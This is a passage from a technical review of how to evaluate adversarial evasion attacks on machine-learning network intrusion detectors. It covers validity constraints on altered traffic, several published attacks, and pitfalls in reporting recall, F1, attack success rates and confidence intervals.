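Suppose a logistic regression detector gives the six-packet flow a malicious probability of 0.82, and raising only the mean packet length to 225 bytes would lower this to 0.38. To reach that mean, the attacker pads every packet by 75 bytes. This adds 450 bytes over two seconds, raising the byte rate from 2,950 to 3,175 bytes per second. If the higher rate adds 0.8 to the model's weighted sum, the probability ends at 0.57 and the detector still flags the flow. With different weights, the side effect could help the attacker.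 A feature-space attack that changes only the mean leaves out this side effect, η.

Attacks can still evade detection under such constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors that met their own constraints. It evaded both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, and producing each altered app took minutes.

### How many edited rows are invalid

An evaluator needs a list of rules to count invalid rows. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For example, if the data has two yes/no features and two records, one with both features off and the other with both on, the only rules left are those that force the two features to be equal. On intrusion and phishing data,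 up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules.

Such rules can be too strict. If no recorded flow lasted longer than two minutes, a longer one may look invalid even though anyone could send it. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore used the least restrictive set of rules that their method could learn, which gives the attacker as much freedom as the data support.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) wrote their rules by hand. They ran seven attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, altering only malicious records, and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. JSMA, which changes few features, and C&W, which makes small changes, produced a higher share of valid examples than FGSM and PGD, which change nearly every feature.

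The filter behind this figure is narrower than the paper's term "numerical dependencies" suggests. For TCP records, the published version checks that a record has exactly one protocol, that yes/no fields contain 0 or 1, and that TCP allows the service and connection flag. It does not compare continuous features with each other. For example, NSL-KDD records include the number of recent connections to the same host and the share of them that failed in a particular way. The filter would accept a record with three connections and a failure rate of 50%, which is impossible.

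The filter may also reject too many records. The paper's text describes rounding yes/no fields to the nearest whole number, but its algorithm converts them to integers, which in most programming languages drops the decimals. Rounding turns 0.95 back into 1, but dropping the decimals turns it into 0, and the record may then have no protocol at all. This could explain why FGSM produced no valid examples when Grini and colleagues used a convolutional neural network (CNN) as the substitute model. An FGSM budget below 0.5 can't push a 0 or a 1 past the midpoint, so proper rounding would have restored every such field. The paper doesn't specify the budget. Either it was very large, or the filter discarded records that it should have repaired.

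### What the fall in "severity" measures

Grini and colleagues then computed adversarial examples on their original network and transferred them to other models, before and after filtering. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Target model | PGD before | PGD after | JSMA before | JSMA after | C&W before | C&W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 | 35.84 | 25.55 |
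| Random forest | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 38.42 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 | 35.29 | 25.75 |
| CNN | 54.38 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 | 8.53 | 1.92 |

The percentages are "severity", which Grini and colleagues never define. It is probably the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, but the total could be counted before or after filtering. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 examples, 200 pass the filter and 100 of those evade the detector. Severity is then 10% of all the examples or 50% of those that passed the filter.

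The percentages after filtering are probably shares of the examples that survived the filter, rather than of the original total. The k-nearest-neighbours evasion rate rose from 35.39% to 44.13% after filtering, but removing examples can't increase the number that evade. A share of the original total could therefore have risen only if the filter's rounding turned detected records into missed ones. If the percentages are shares of the survivors, the CNN detected almost every PGD example that survived, but the 0.16% is not enough to work out how many did.

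It also means that the rise for JSMA does not necessarily show that constraints strengthen an attack. The filter simply removed examples that were easier for that model to detect than the ones that remained. Grini and colleagues conclude that restricting examples to valid inputs "often amplifies" their impact, but severity rose in only one of the 42 combinations of model and attack they tested.

After filtering, JSMA, DeepFool, PGD and the related Basic Iterative Method also all ended at exactly 4.27% against the random forest. Four algorithms are unlikely to produce equally effective valid attacks by chance. A simpler explanation is that filtering left mostly the same records each time, with few meaningful changes, and that the forest already missed some of them before the attack. Measuring the forest's miss rate on the unmodified versions of these records would test this explanation.

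### Why filtering can understate the attacker

Discarding invalid examples helps show that an unconstrained attack overstates the danger, but it gives a poor estimate of what a competent attacker could do. FGSM and PGD search without checking validity, so most of their output is invalid. The filter then drops those flows from the test without trying any other change to them.

Suppose an unconstrained attack alters 100 malicious flows, 90 of the altered flows are invalid, and one of the remaining ten evades the detector. The study might report a success rate of 10% of the valid flows or 1% of all flows. But padding and delays that obey every rule might have hidden 40 of the original flows. Filtering the attack's output can't reveal this, because the attack didn't search for valid changes. For the same reason, the absence of valid FGSM examples against a CNN is weak evidence that the CNN is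 robust. Grini and colleagues suggest that complex models resist constrained attacks better, but they did not run an attack that searched within the constraints.

Sheatsley and colleagues repaired invalid examples instead of discarding them. A solver changes the offending features until the example satisfies the learned rules or the budget runs out. This keeps more examples in the test, but a repair can undo the evasion because the solver checks only for validity. They therefore designed an attack whose output is easier to repair.

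Even so, they found that enforcing the constraints raised model accuracy under attack by up to 34%, which suggests that the constraints offer some protection. However, *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sheatsley and others as finding that network constraints do not significantly improve robustness. The findings may differ because some attacks search the valid region better than others. If so, a result from a single algorithm is weak evidence about the constraints themselves.

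### Attacks with the constraints built in

Several recent attacks apply their constraints during the search. Their reported success rates are high, but the attacks differ in how close they come to real traffic.

*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents ETA, a transfer attack that never queries its target. ETA builds its attack on a substitute model that combines neural networks with decision trees. It selects features that are both important to the substitute and easy to exploit, then changes only those. After each step it applies three corrections. A mask freezes features that might break the protocol or the attack if changed, clipping keeps each value within the range recorded for that type of attack, and equations recalculate dependent features, such as the mean payload from the total payload and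 the packet count.

ETA had an average success rate of about 70% across a range of models. On a recording of the Mirai botnet, 62.76% of its examples evaded a random forest, compared with 12.10% for C&W and none for JSMA. Constraints evidently do not have to make an attack weak, but ETA also used a better substitute model than the other two attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. Validity is also especially doubtful in the Mirai test because its features are running statistics over several time windows, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that traffic constraints are hard to express in such features.

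Zhang and colleagues also tested ETA on a laboratory network of twelve servers. Detection fell from 92% to 12% for botnet traffic, from 95% to 5% for password guessing, from 97% to 13% for port scans and from 98% to 16% for distributed denial of service. The recordings were new, but the attack still edited features, and they state that their method does not directly modify the packet sequence. They report no test of whether the altered traffic would still have worked as an attack, for example whether an altered flood would still have overloaded the server.

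PLAA, the attack by You and colleagues, uses a reinforcement-learning agent to modify a malicious flow one packet at a time. The agent can lengthen the header or payload, change the gap before the packet and add flags. The program then recalculates the flow features from the modified packets, so no row can have a mean above its maximum. The agent's reward rises when the detector's output moves towards benign and falls when the traffic rate drifts from the original or the padding grows. Training the agent requires feedback from the detector, which makes PLAA's attacker more privileged than ETA's.

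You et al. tested five types of attack against six detectors. On average, PLAA hid 92.78% of the flows that the detector had caught before they were altered, ranging from 87.4% to 96.9%. It did worst on slow denial-of-service attacks, which work by sending very little traffic. Padding helps these attacks evade the detector, but it also raises their rate, which makes them less effective.

Building a flow from packets does not guarantee that the attack still works. You et al. measured how much length, timing and rate had changed from the original traffic. For password guessing tested against one neural network, the rate changed by 76% on average. They attribute the evasion to a slowdown. If the rate fell by that much, the attack would take about four times as long. An attacker might accept the delay, but the success rate does not account for it.

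Other changes could break the attack. A server may read padding as part of a command, and a packet with an added RST flag can end the connection. You et al. do not report replaying the flows or running the altered attacks against a server. One of their datasets, NSL-KDD, is a table of connection records, and they do not explain how they matched those records to packets.

NetDiffuser, by Kumar and colleagues, works in feature space. It groups features by how strongly they correlate and alters only those weakly correlated with the rest. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data, then moves each altered row closer to the training data. The attacker has full access to the detector.

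Weakly correlated features can still constrain each other. Kumar and colleagues give the minimum forward packet length as an example of a feature that is safe to change, but it can never exceed the mean forward packet length. Their other example, the minimum backward packet length, depends on what the victim sends.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence of realism is statistical. On UNSW-NB15, their altered rows were much closer to the original data than those from plain FGSM, with a Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 0.0187 instead of 0.1519. They also checked a subset by hand for implausible values. Neither check can establish that a flow is still malicious, because harmless traffic, such as an ordinary visit to a website, is also realistic.

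NetDiffuser's success rate is the relative loss of accuracy after a separate filter has removed suspected adversarial examples. With one small neural network on UNSW-NB15, accuracy fell from 89.12% to 65.71% under NetDiffuser and to 16.43% under plain FGSM. The filter then raised accuracy under FGSM to 62.23% but lowered it under NetDiffuser to 46.84%. This gives NetDiffuser a success rate of 47.45% against 30.18% for FGSM, even though FGSM reduced accuracy far more before filtering. Accuracy also includes errors on benign flows, so the success rate is not the share of attacks that evaded detection.

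A newer timing attack, described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), comes closer to real traffic in that it moved only the timestamps of recorded packets and recalculated five features for each two-second window. It used no queries and no substitute model. Its success against a neural network ranged from almost nothing for several attack types to 96.3% for a slow form of distributed denial of service. Some of that success came from windows that the attack had emptied, which produce no record for the detector to classify. Ennaji and colleagues also calculated success for the surviving windows alone, which separates misclassified windows from emptied ones.

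| Attack | What it changes | Attacker's access | Reported result | Check on the altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA (Zhang and colleagues) | Selected features, with fixed rules | Some training data and features, no queries | About 70% average success | Rules applied during the search |
| PLAA (You and colleagues) | Packet padding, timing and flags | Detector's output | 92.78% of flows detected before the attack | Change in length, timing and rate |
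| NetDiffuser (Kumar and colleagues) | Weakly correlated features | Full model | 47.45% relative loss of accuracy after a filter, in one test | Statistical distance and a manual look |
| Phantom State (Ennaji and colleagues) | Packet times | None | Near 0% to 96.3%, by attack type | Arithmetic consistency of the features |

The rates in the table have different denominators, so they can't be used as a ranking. None of the four teams reports running an altered attack against a live victim. Such a test would also capture the victim's replies to the altered packets, which may be different or slower and so change the backward features. An experiment that alters only the recorded forward packets keeps the victim's replies to the original ones.

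Ennaji and colleagues' results show why evaluators should also test the validity checker. In their timing attack, the consistency check flagged 2.6% to 15.1% of windows for backdoor traffic and 7.5% to 47.7% for ransomware, compared with roughly 44% to 67% for attacks that edited features freely. But the timing attack's features came from actual lists of timestamps, so they should be arithmetically possible. Ennaji and colleagues attribute the violations to edge cases in windows with few packets. If so, the checker was rejecting rows that packets had produced, and some of the violations in the freely edited rows may be spurious too.

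### Feature-space tests as a cheap worst case

There is still a good argument for editing features. Every row that real packets can produce is in the feature space, so an attacker who can edit any feature has at least as many options as one who must send packets. A detector that withstands the first attacker should withstand the second too. Feature-space tests also work on datasets that come without packets, and they are quick enough to repeat whenever someone retrains the detector. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, plain FGSM ran in two to five seconds per dataset, while You and colleagues trained their packet-level agent for 4,000 episodes.

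A feature-space attack is a worst-case test only if its budget covers the changes a real attacker can make. The budget usually keeps each feature within ε of its original value, but attackers on a real network don't have to stay within that limit. If durations range from 0 to 120 seconds, as in the earlier example, an attacker who holds back the last packet for a minute changes the scaled duration by 0.5, ten times a budget of 0.05. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise found that a cap on feature changes is less relevant for attacks on real objects. A detector can therefore pass the feature-space test and still miss traffic that is easy to send.

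The attack also has to suit the detector. FGSM, for instance, relies on gradients, and a decision tree has no useful ones. A small drop in the detector's scores is reassuring only if several strong attacks all failed to cause a larger drop, using a budget that covers the changes a sender can really make to the traffic.

A large drop in a feature-space test is harder to interpret, because the altered rows that caused it may describe traffic that could not exist. The drop justifies a traffic-space test, but it should not be reported as the share of attacks that would evade the detector. Feature-space tests are best for finding weaknesses quickly and for comparing versions of the same detector. An estimate of how much malicious traffic an attacker could hide has to start from packets.

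### What to verify and report

1. State whether the attack changed features, recorded packets or a live attack, and which machines' packets the attacker controlled.
2. Recalculate all features from the altered packets, using the same program and settings as for the clean baseline. If only flow records are available, list every equation and inequality that the attack had to obey.
3. Run the validity checker on unaltered traffic first. It should accept nearly all of it. Then try it on rows that are known to be impossible, such as one with a mean above the maximum.
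4. Give the number of flows that the attack started with, the number that were valid and the number that evaded the detector. Report success as a share of both the original and the valid flows, along with the clean miss rate on the valid ones.
5. Include at least one attack that searches within the constraints. Filtering the output of an unconstrained attack is not a substitute.
6. Choose a test of function for each type of attack before altering anything. It could be the server's response time during a flood, the number of password guesses that arrive per minute or the share of ports that a scan covers. Count an evasion as successful only if the attack also passes this test, and report how much slower or weaker it became.
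7. Send the altered traffic through the firewalls and proxies that would stand in front of the detector.
8. Count flows or windows that vanished, split or merged separately from those that the detector classified as benign.
9. Express the largest changes in seconds, bytes and packets as well as in ε, so that readers can judge whether a sender could make them.

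## Computing the drop in recall and F1

The evaluator scores the detector on the clean baseline and on the altered flows, then subtracts one score from the other. The size of the drop depends heavily on which scores are compared. In Alatawi's experiments, which tested fifteen models against eight attacks on NF-UQ-NIDS, a neural network's macro F1 fell by 14 percentage points and its recall by 35, but on the altered flows alone, its recall must have fallen by about 74 points.

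### Which flows the attack alters

An evasion attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as benign and has no reason to alter benign traffic. If only malicious flows change and the threshold stays the same, the number of false positives can't change. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) therefore leaves false positives out of its results and mainly reports recall.

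Running an attack such as FGSM on the whole test set, rather than only on the malicious flows, also pushes benign flows towards looking malicious. This may have happened in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), where FGSM reduced the precision and recall of an undefended neural network to below 0.13. Suppose both started at 0.95, roughly the clean level in that paper. For every 1,000 malicious flows, the network would raise 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If the attack left 130 correct alarms and did not change the benign flows, precision would still be 130/180, or 0.72. For precision to fall to 0.13, false alarms would have to rise from 50 to 870. Either the attack altered benign flows too, or the scores are averages over several classes, where mistaking one kind of intrusion for another also lowers precision.

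An attacker can aim to cause false alarms, which waste the defenders' time. These attacks need a separate score from attacks that aim to go undetected. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of detectors for the network inside a car, reports a success rate for each type.

### Altered flows mixed with unaltered ones

The altered flows can replace the original malicious flows in the test set or join them. If they join them, the detector's recall is a weighted average:

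recall on the mixture = (1 − w) × clean recall + w × recall on altered flows

Here w is the altered share of all malicious flows in the test set. Alatawi's test set has 1,036,823 benign flows, 230,879 unaltered malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones, so w = 205,224 / 436,103 ≈ 0.471. The neural network's recall was 0.92 on clean data and 0.57 on the mixture. If r is its recall on the altered flows alone, then

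0.57 = 0.529 × 0.92 + 0.471 × r

r = (0.57 − 0.529 × 0.92) / 0.471 ≈ 0.18

The published figures have only two decimals, so r could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.19. The network therefore missed about 82% of the altered flows, although a recall of 0.57 suggests that it caught more than half. This network was the substitute model for the transfer attacks, so its own result is from a white-box attack.

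The averages across all fifteen models provide a check on this calculation. Average recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67, which implies a recall of about 0.44 on the altered flows and an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.56. Alatawi gives the same average ASR in the body of the paper. The abstract and conclusion give 0.41, but that ASR would imply an average recall of 0.74 on the mixture, not the reported 0.67.

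The formula also implies that the drop in recall on the mixture equals w times the drop on the altered flows. If altered flows made up 10% of the malicious traffic in the test set, the neural network's recall would fall by about 7 points instead of 35, with no change in the detector or the attack. A mixture could be a fair forecast for a network where some attackers disguise their traffic and others don't. But the evaluator would need evidence for the proportion, and in most experiments it is determined by how many samples the attack produced.

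### Flows that the detector already missed

ASR avoids dilution because it counts only altered flows, but it can include flows that the detector would have missed anyway. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS*, Alatwi (2024; also spelled Alatawi) attacked a neural network trained on wireless sensor network data and measured the share of attack records that it classified as benign. This "evasion rate" was 2% before any attack. Targeted C&W left it at 2%, so the attack had no net effect. Targeted ZOO lowered it to 1.41%, so the altered records were slightly easier to detect than the originals.

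*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same problem because it measures attack success by the false negative rate. Zhang and colleagues also divide by all altered samples, but they list each model's clean recall beside its ASR, so readers can correct for the samples the model missed before the attack. On the Mirai recording, one of their sequence models had a clean recall of 0.84 and the random forest 0.99. An ASR of 16% would be no evidence of an effect on the sequence model, which already missed 16% of malicious samples, but it would show a substantial effect on the forest.

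The alternative is to count only samples that the detector classified correctly before the attack, as *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it makes models harder to compare because each is scored on a different set of samples. A weak detector may catch only the most conspicuous attacks, which are probably also the hardest to disguise, so it could seem more robust than a detector that also catches subtle ones. A fairer comparison uses only samples that all of the models caught before the attack. This leaves a smaller and easier test set, so the evaluator should also report the number of excluded samples.

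### Percentage points and percent

A fall in recall from 0.92 to 0.57 is a drop of 35 percentage points, or 38% of the original recall. Studies often call either one a "drop" without saying which they mean. For Alatawi's neural network, the possible headline figures are:

| Measure | Before | After | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, mixture | 0.95 | 0.81 | 14 | 15% |
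| Recall, mixture | 0.92 | 0.57 | 35 | 38% |
| Recall, altered flows only | 0.92 | about 0.18 | 74 | 81% |

The choice can also change which model looks more robust. The next table applies the dilution formula to two of Alatawi's other models: a simple linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis, or LDA) and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP).

| Model | Clean recall | Recall on altered flows | ASR | Drop in points | Relative drop |
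|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 15 | 35% |
| MLP | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 23 | 26% |

LDA looks far more vulnerable than the MLP by ASR and somewhat more vulnerable by relative drop, but less vulnerable by the drop in percentage points. Most of its high ASR comes from the 57% of malicious flows that it missed before the attack. Someone choosing between the two detectors should compare recall on altered flows, where the MLP is clearly better.

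Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, use a relative measure called the performance drop rate (PDR):

PDR = (clean F1 − adversarial F1) / clean F1 × 100%

They calculate PDR separately for each class, replacing the clean samples of that class with adversarial ones from a generative model. PDR is positive when F1 falls and negative when it rises. Their values range from −337.5% to 100%.

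The extreme negative value comes from an MLP tested on infiltration attacks, a class with only seven test samples. Exactly this value would result if the model detected one of the seven clean samples, with two false positives, and then all seven adversarial samples, with the same two false positives. F1 would rise from 0.20 to 0.875, a gain of 67.5 points, or 337.5% of the starting value. Basuki and Kurniasih do not report these counts, but the same reasoning also reproduces their figure of −9.80% for another model, whose published precision and recall correspond to six detections and three false positives on the clean samples.

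The PDR has no lower limit as the clean F1 approaches zero, so it should always appear with both F1 scores and the number of samples. It also can't show why the altered samples were easier to recognise. Here, the models with negative PDRs had trained on output from the same generator.

Relative changes are also easy to misstate. Alatawi reports that adversarial training lowered the average ASR from 0.56 to 0.25 and calls this a reduction of 44.46%. The reduction was about 55%, and the reported figure is roughly the share that remained (0.25 / 0.56, or about 45%).

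### Why F1 can rise while recall falls

F1 depends on recall, on the false positive rate (FPR) and on prevalence, the malicious share of the test set. Dividing the four counts of the confusion matrix by the number of malicious flows makes this explicit:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × b)

where b is the number of benign flows per malicious flow, or (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. Adding malicious flows makes b smaller, so the same FPR does less damage to F1.

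This accounts for the result of Alatawi's linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose macro F1 rose by one point although its recall fell. An FPR of about 0.17 fits its published scores. The clean test set has 4.49 benign flows per malicious one, and the mixture has 2.38. The F1 for the malicious class is therefore

clean: 2 × 0.82 / (1 + 0.82 + 0.17 × 4.49) ≈ 0.63

mixture: 2 × 0.73 / (1 + 0.73 + 0.17 × 2.38) ≈ 0.68

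The extra malicious flows raised precision from about 0.52 to 0.64. F1 for the benign class fell from about 0.89 to 0.85 because the flows that the model called benign now included more attacks. Averaging the two classes gives the published rise of one point.

The apparent improvement comes entirely from the make-up of the test set. If altered flows had replaced the originals one for one, prevalence would have stayed at 18%. The model's recall on altered flows was about 0.63, so its macro F1 would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.70.

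Prevalence affects the size of the drop in F1 even when prevalence is the same before and after the attack. The table uses the SGD model's FPR of 0.17 and a fall in recall from 0.82 to 0.63.

| Prevalence | F1 before | F1 after | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 12 | 15% |
| 18% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 11 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 2 | 22% |

At a prevalence of 1%, F1 is already so low that the attack can hardly lower it further in absolute terms. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) connects this to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare intrusions are when judging an alarm. An F1 drop measured on a balanced test set does not carry over to a real network, where malicious flows may be much rarer than 1%. Anyone who has the recall and the FPR can recalculate F1 for their own network.

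Many false alarms can hide a loss of recall in a similar way. In Alatawi's results, quadratic discriminant analysis had the largest fall in recall, from 0.97 to 0.61, but its macro F1 only fell from 0.46 to 0.43. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 65% of benign flows before the attack, so it was barely usable to begin with. A random forest lost slightly less recall (32 points instead of 36) but much more macro F1 (13 points instead of 3).

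Nearly equal F1 scores can also come from very different errors. Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026), in *Jev-IDS*, compared several detectors on the same 2,000 flows from NSL-KDD. A random forest trained on eight labelled flows per category had an F1 of 0.865, and Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, had 0.854. But the forest's precision was 0.794 and its recall 0.950, while Jev's were 0.942 and 0.783. The forest raised about 280 false alarms and Jev about 54. If an evasion study reports only F1, readers can't tell which kind of detector was attacked.

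### The Robustness Index

Alatawi proposes a single score that combines performance on the mixture with resistance to evasion:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

The Robustness Index (RI) runs from 0 to 1. For the average of the fifteen models, it is (0.79 + 0.80 − 0.56 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.68.

Two very different detectors can have the same RI. The neural network had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, a macro F1 of 0.81 and an implied ASR of 0.82, which gives an RI of 0.59. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, also had an RI of 0.59, from a balanced accuracy of 0.67, a macro F1 of 0.68 and an implied ASR of 0.59. But the neural network caught 92% of unaltered attacks and 18% of altered ones, while naive Bayes caught 54% and about 41%. A defender who expects few altered attacks would want the neural network, and one who expects many might prefer naive Bayes.

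A detector that raises an alarm on every flow is another useful test. Nothing evades it, so its ASR is zero. On Alatawi's mixture, its balanced accuracy would be 0.50 and its macro F1 would be 0.23, giving an RI of 0.58. This useless detector would score almost as well as the neural network and better than LDA, whose RI works out at 0.54.

The index also depends on the mixture of flows in the test set. Without the unaltered attacks, the neural network's RI would drop from 0.59 to about 0.45. The index also partly counts the same failures twice, because each altered flow that evades detection raises ASR and lowers balanced accuracy. Alatawi sensibly presents the RI as a supplement to the individual metrics rather than a replacement, because ranking models by the RI alone would treat a point of ASR as worth exactly as much as a point of balanced accuracy.

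### Averages over classes, attacks and datasets

Averaging can hide poor performance on one part of the test set. Suppose the altered flows were the only malicious flows in Alatawi's test set. The neural network would detect 18% of them, and its F1 for the malicious class would be about 0.28. Its macro F1 would be about 0.60, because it still classifies benign flows well. Its weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, would be about 0.81. Only the F1 for the malicious class makes the detector's failure obvious.

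Groups other than classes also matter when F1 is averaged. An August 2026 experiment sorted attack types into three kinds of 5G service and measured F1 for each on unaltered traffic. The scores were 0.981, 0.956 and 0.483. The weighted F1 was 0.928 because the largest service also had the best score, while giving the services equal weight lowered it to 0.807. The operator of the third service could not tell from either average that its F1 was below 0.5.

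Averages over attacks can understate the danger because an attacker who knows which method transfers best can use that one. Alatawi's average ASR of 0.56 gives eight attacks equal weight. For PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, the median ASR across models was between 0.82 and 0.88. For HopSkipJump and one version of C&W, the averages were 0.53 and 0.47. The most demanding measure counts a flow as evading detection if any attack succeeds on it, which requires running every attack on the same flows. Alatawi may not have done this. Each attack has 25,653 test samples, which is one ninth of the malicious test flows after rounding and suggests that different attacks may have altered different parts of the data.

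An average over two datasets may be far from the result on either one. In Alatwi's thesis, a targeted C&W attack had an evasion rate of 36.36% on the wireless sensor data and 0.89% on traffic from Internet of Things devices, for an average of 18.63%.

### Comparing the same flows before and after

The best comparison uses the same malicious flows in original and altered form, and records what happened to each one. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows before an attack and 600 after it. Recall has fallen by 30 points, but several outcomes could lie behind that figure. The attack may have hidden 300 flows and exposed none, or it may have hidden 350 and exposed 50 that the detector had previously missed:

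| | Detected after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected before** | 550 | 350 |
| **Missed before** | 50 | 50 |

Among flows detected before the attack, the ASR is 300/900 = 33% in the first case and 350/900 = 39% in the second. The relative drop in recall is 33% in both cases, so it understates this ASR whenever the attack exposes flows that the model had missed. A careful attacker would leave the 50 exposed flows in the second case unaltered, and recall would then fall to 55% instead of 60%.

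Pairing also matters for Alatawi's figures. The neural network's recall on altered flows was calculated from its clean recall on all malicious flows. If the attacks started from an easier or harder subset, the drop would include that difference. A paired study avoids this by scoring the same flows before and after altering them.

McNemar's test is a standard way to decide whether a paired difference could be due to chance. It uses only the flows whose outcome differs and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Severo and colleagues used it to compare detectors, but it works equally well for one detector before and after an attack. On attack types absent from the labelled examples, with one example per category, Jev and a general language model disagreed in 118 cases. Jev was right in 74 and the language model in 44. The test gave p = 0.007, so a split at least this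 uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

This p-value assumes that the 900 pairs are independent, but they come from 300 flows, each classified three times with different labelled examples. If each flow had received the same answer all three times, the evidence would amount to about 25 flows against 15, and p would be about 0.15. The correct p-value is probably between the reported one and 0.15.

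### Uncertainty by campaign

Flows from one attack campaign are often too similar to count as independent observations. If a port scan opens 10,000 nearly identical connections, an adversarial attack that hides one of them will probably hide most of them. The 10,000 flows then provide little more than one observation of how well the adversarial attack hides port scans.

Suppose the 1,000 flows in the paired example came from 10 campaigns of 100 flows each. If all the flows were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point drop would be about ±3.5 points. If outcomes within a campaign had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as large. The sample would then be only as informative as about 20 independent flows, and the interval would widen to about ±25 points.

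The campaign bootstrap is a simple way to account for this without estimating the correlation. The evaluator draws whole campaigns at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many campaigns as the test set, keeping the original and altered versions of each flow together. The evaluator then recalculates the drop and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With only three or four campaigns, the interval would be unreliable, and reporting the drop for each campaign is more honest.

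Repeating an experiment with different random seeds does not solve this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports results over five seeds and notes that flows from one attack session have almost identical statistics. One neural network's detection rate for known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2% when it was tested on later flows instead of a random selection. Five random splits of the same sessions would reveal little of this variation. A narrow range of results across seeds is evidence that training is stable, but only weak evidence of how the attack would perform on traffic from a new campaign.

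### Curves over the perturbation budget

The measured drop depends on the perturbation budget. One detector may lose almost no recall at ε = 0.05 and most of it at 0.1, while another declines steadily, so the choice of budget can change which one looks more robust. The evaluator should therefore plot recall on altered flows at several budgets, starting from zero, where it must equal the clean recall.

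*Protocol-Aware Auditing* measures evasion success at five budgets from 0.01 to 0.3 and summarises each curve by its average height:

average success = [1 / (εₘ − ε₁)] × Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2 × (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the success rate at budget εᵢ, and m is the number of budgets. The paper abbreviates this average as nAUC, but it is unrelated to AUC-ROC. The average was 64.09% for FGSM and 52.86% for PGD. After a repair step made the altered flows obey protocol rules, the averages fell to 57.86% and 44.99%.

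This average gives a lot of weight to wide gaps between budgets. The range from 0.1 to 0.3 accounts for 69% of the average, even though changes that large may be the least realistic. At ε = 0.1, repair lowered the success rate by 12.2 points for FGSM and 15.8 for PGD, roughly twice the fall in the averages. An evaluator who knows which changes a sender could make should report the result at the matching budget as well as the average.

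Curves can also reveal a badly run attack. A larger budget ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as ε grows. If the measured success falls, the algorithm has failed to find available changes. PGD's lower average is suspicious for a similar reason, since many small steps should normally do at least as well as FGSM's single step within the same budget. PGD may have used too few steps, or steps that were too small for the larger budgets.

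Some attacks use only part of their budget, so the actual change is worth measuring too. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* takes the largest change to any field in each malicious packet and averages it over all packets. Recall can then be plotted against this average.

### A minimum reporting table

The entries below continue the example of 1,000 malicious flows from 10 campaigns and add 9,000 benign flows. The altered flows replace their originals, and the threshold stays fixed.

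| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Flows altered | Malicious only, all 1,000 |
| Unaltered malicious flows in the attacked test set | None |
| TP, FN, FP and TN before the attack | 900, 100, 90 and 8,910 |
| TP, FN, FP and TN after the attack | 600, 400, 90 and 8,910 |
| Prevalence | 10% before and after |
| Recall | 0.90 to 0.60: 30 points, or 33% |
| Precision | 0.91 to 0.87 |
| F1 for the malicious class | 0.90 to 0.71: 19 points, or 21% |
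| Paired outcomes | 350 newly missed, 50 newly detected |
| ASR, all altered flows | 40%, compared with 10% missed before the attack |
| ASR, previously detected flows | 39% of 900 |
| 95% interval for the drop in recall, by campaign | About 5 to 55 points |
| Breakdown | Recall before and after for each attack class and campaign |
| Attack strength | Recall for each attack at each budget, with the strongest attack identified |

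## Reading AUC-ROC and choosing the alarm threshold

Recall and F1 measure a detector's performance at one alarm threshold, while AUC-ROC measures how well its scores rank malicious flows above benign ones, regardless of the threshold. An attack can therefore sharply lower recall and F1 without changing AUC-ROC.

### From scores to an area

Suppose a detector gives four malicious flows scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign flows scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold above 0.9 raises no alarms. As the threshold drops, each malicious flow it passes adds 1/4 to recall and each benign flow adds 1/5 to the FPR. Plotting recall against the FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1). AUC-ROC is the area under this curve.

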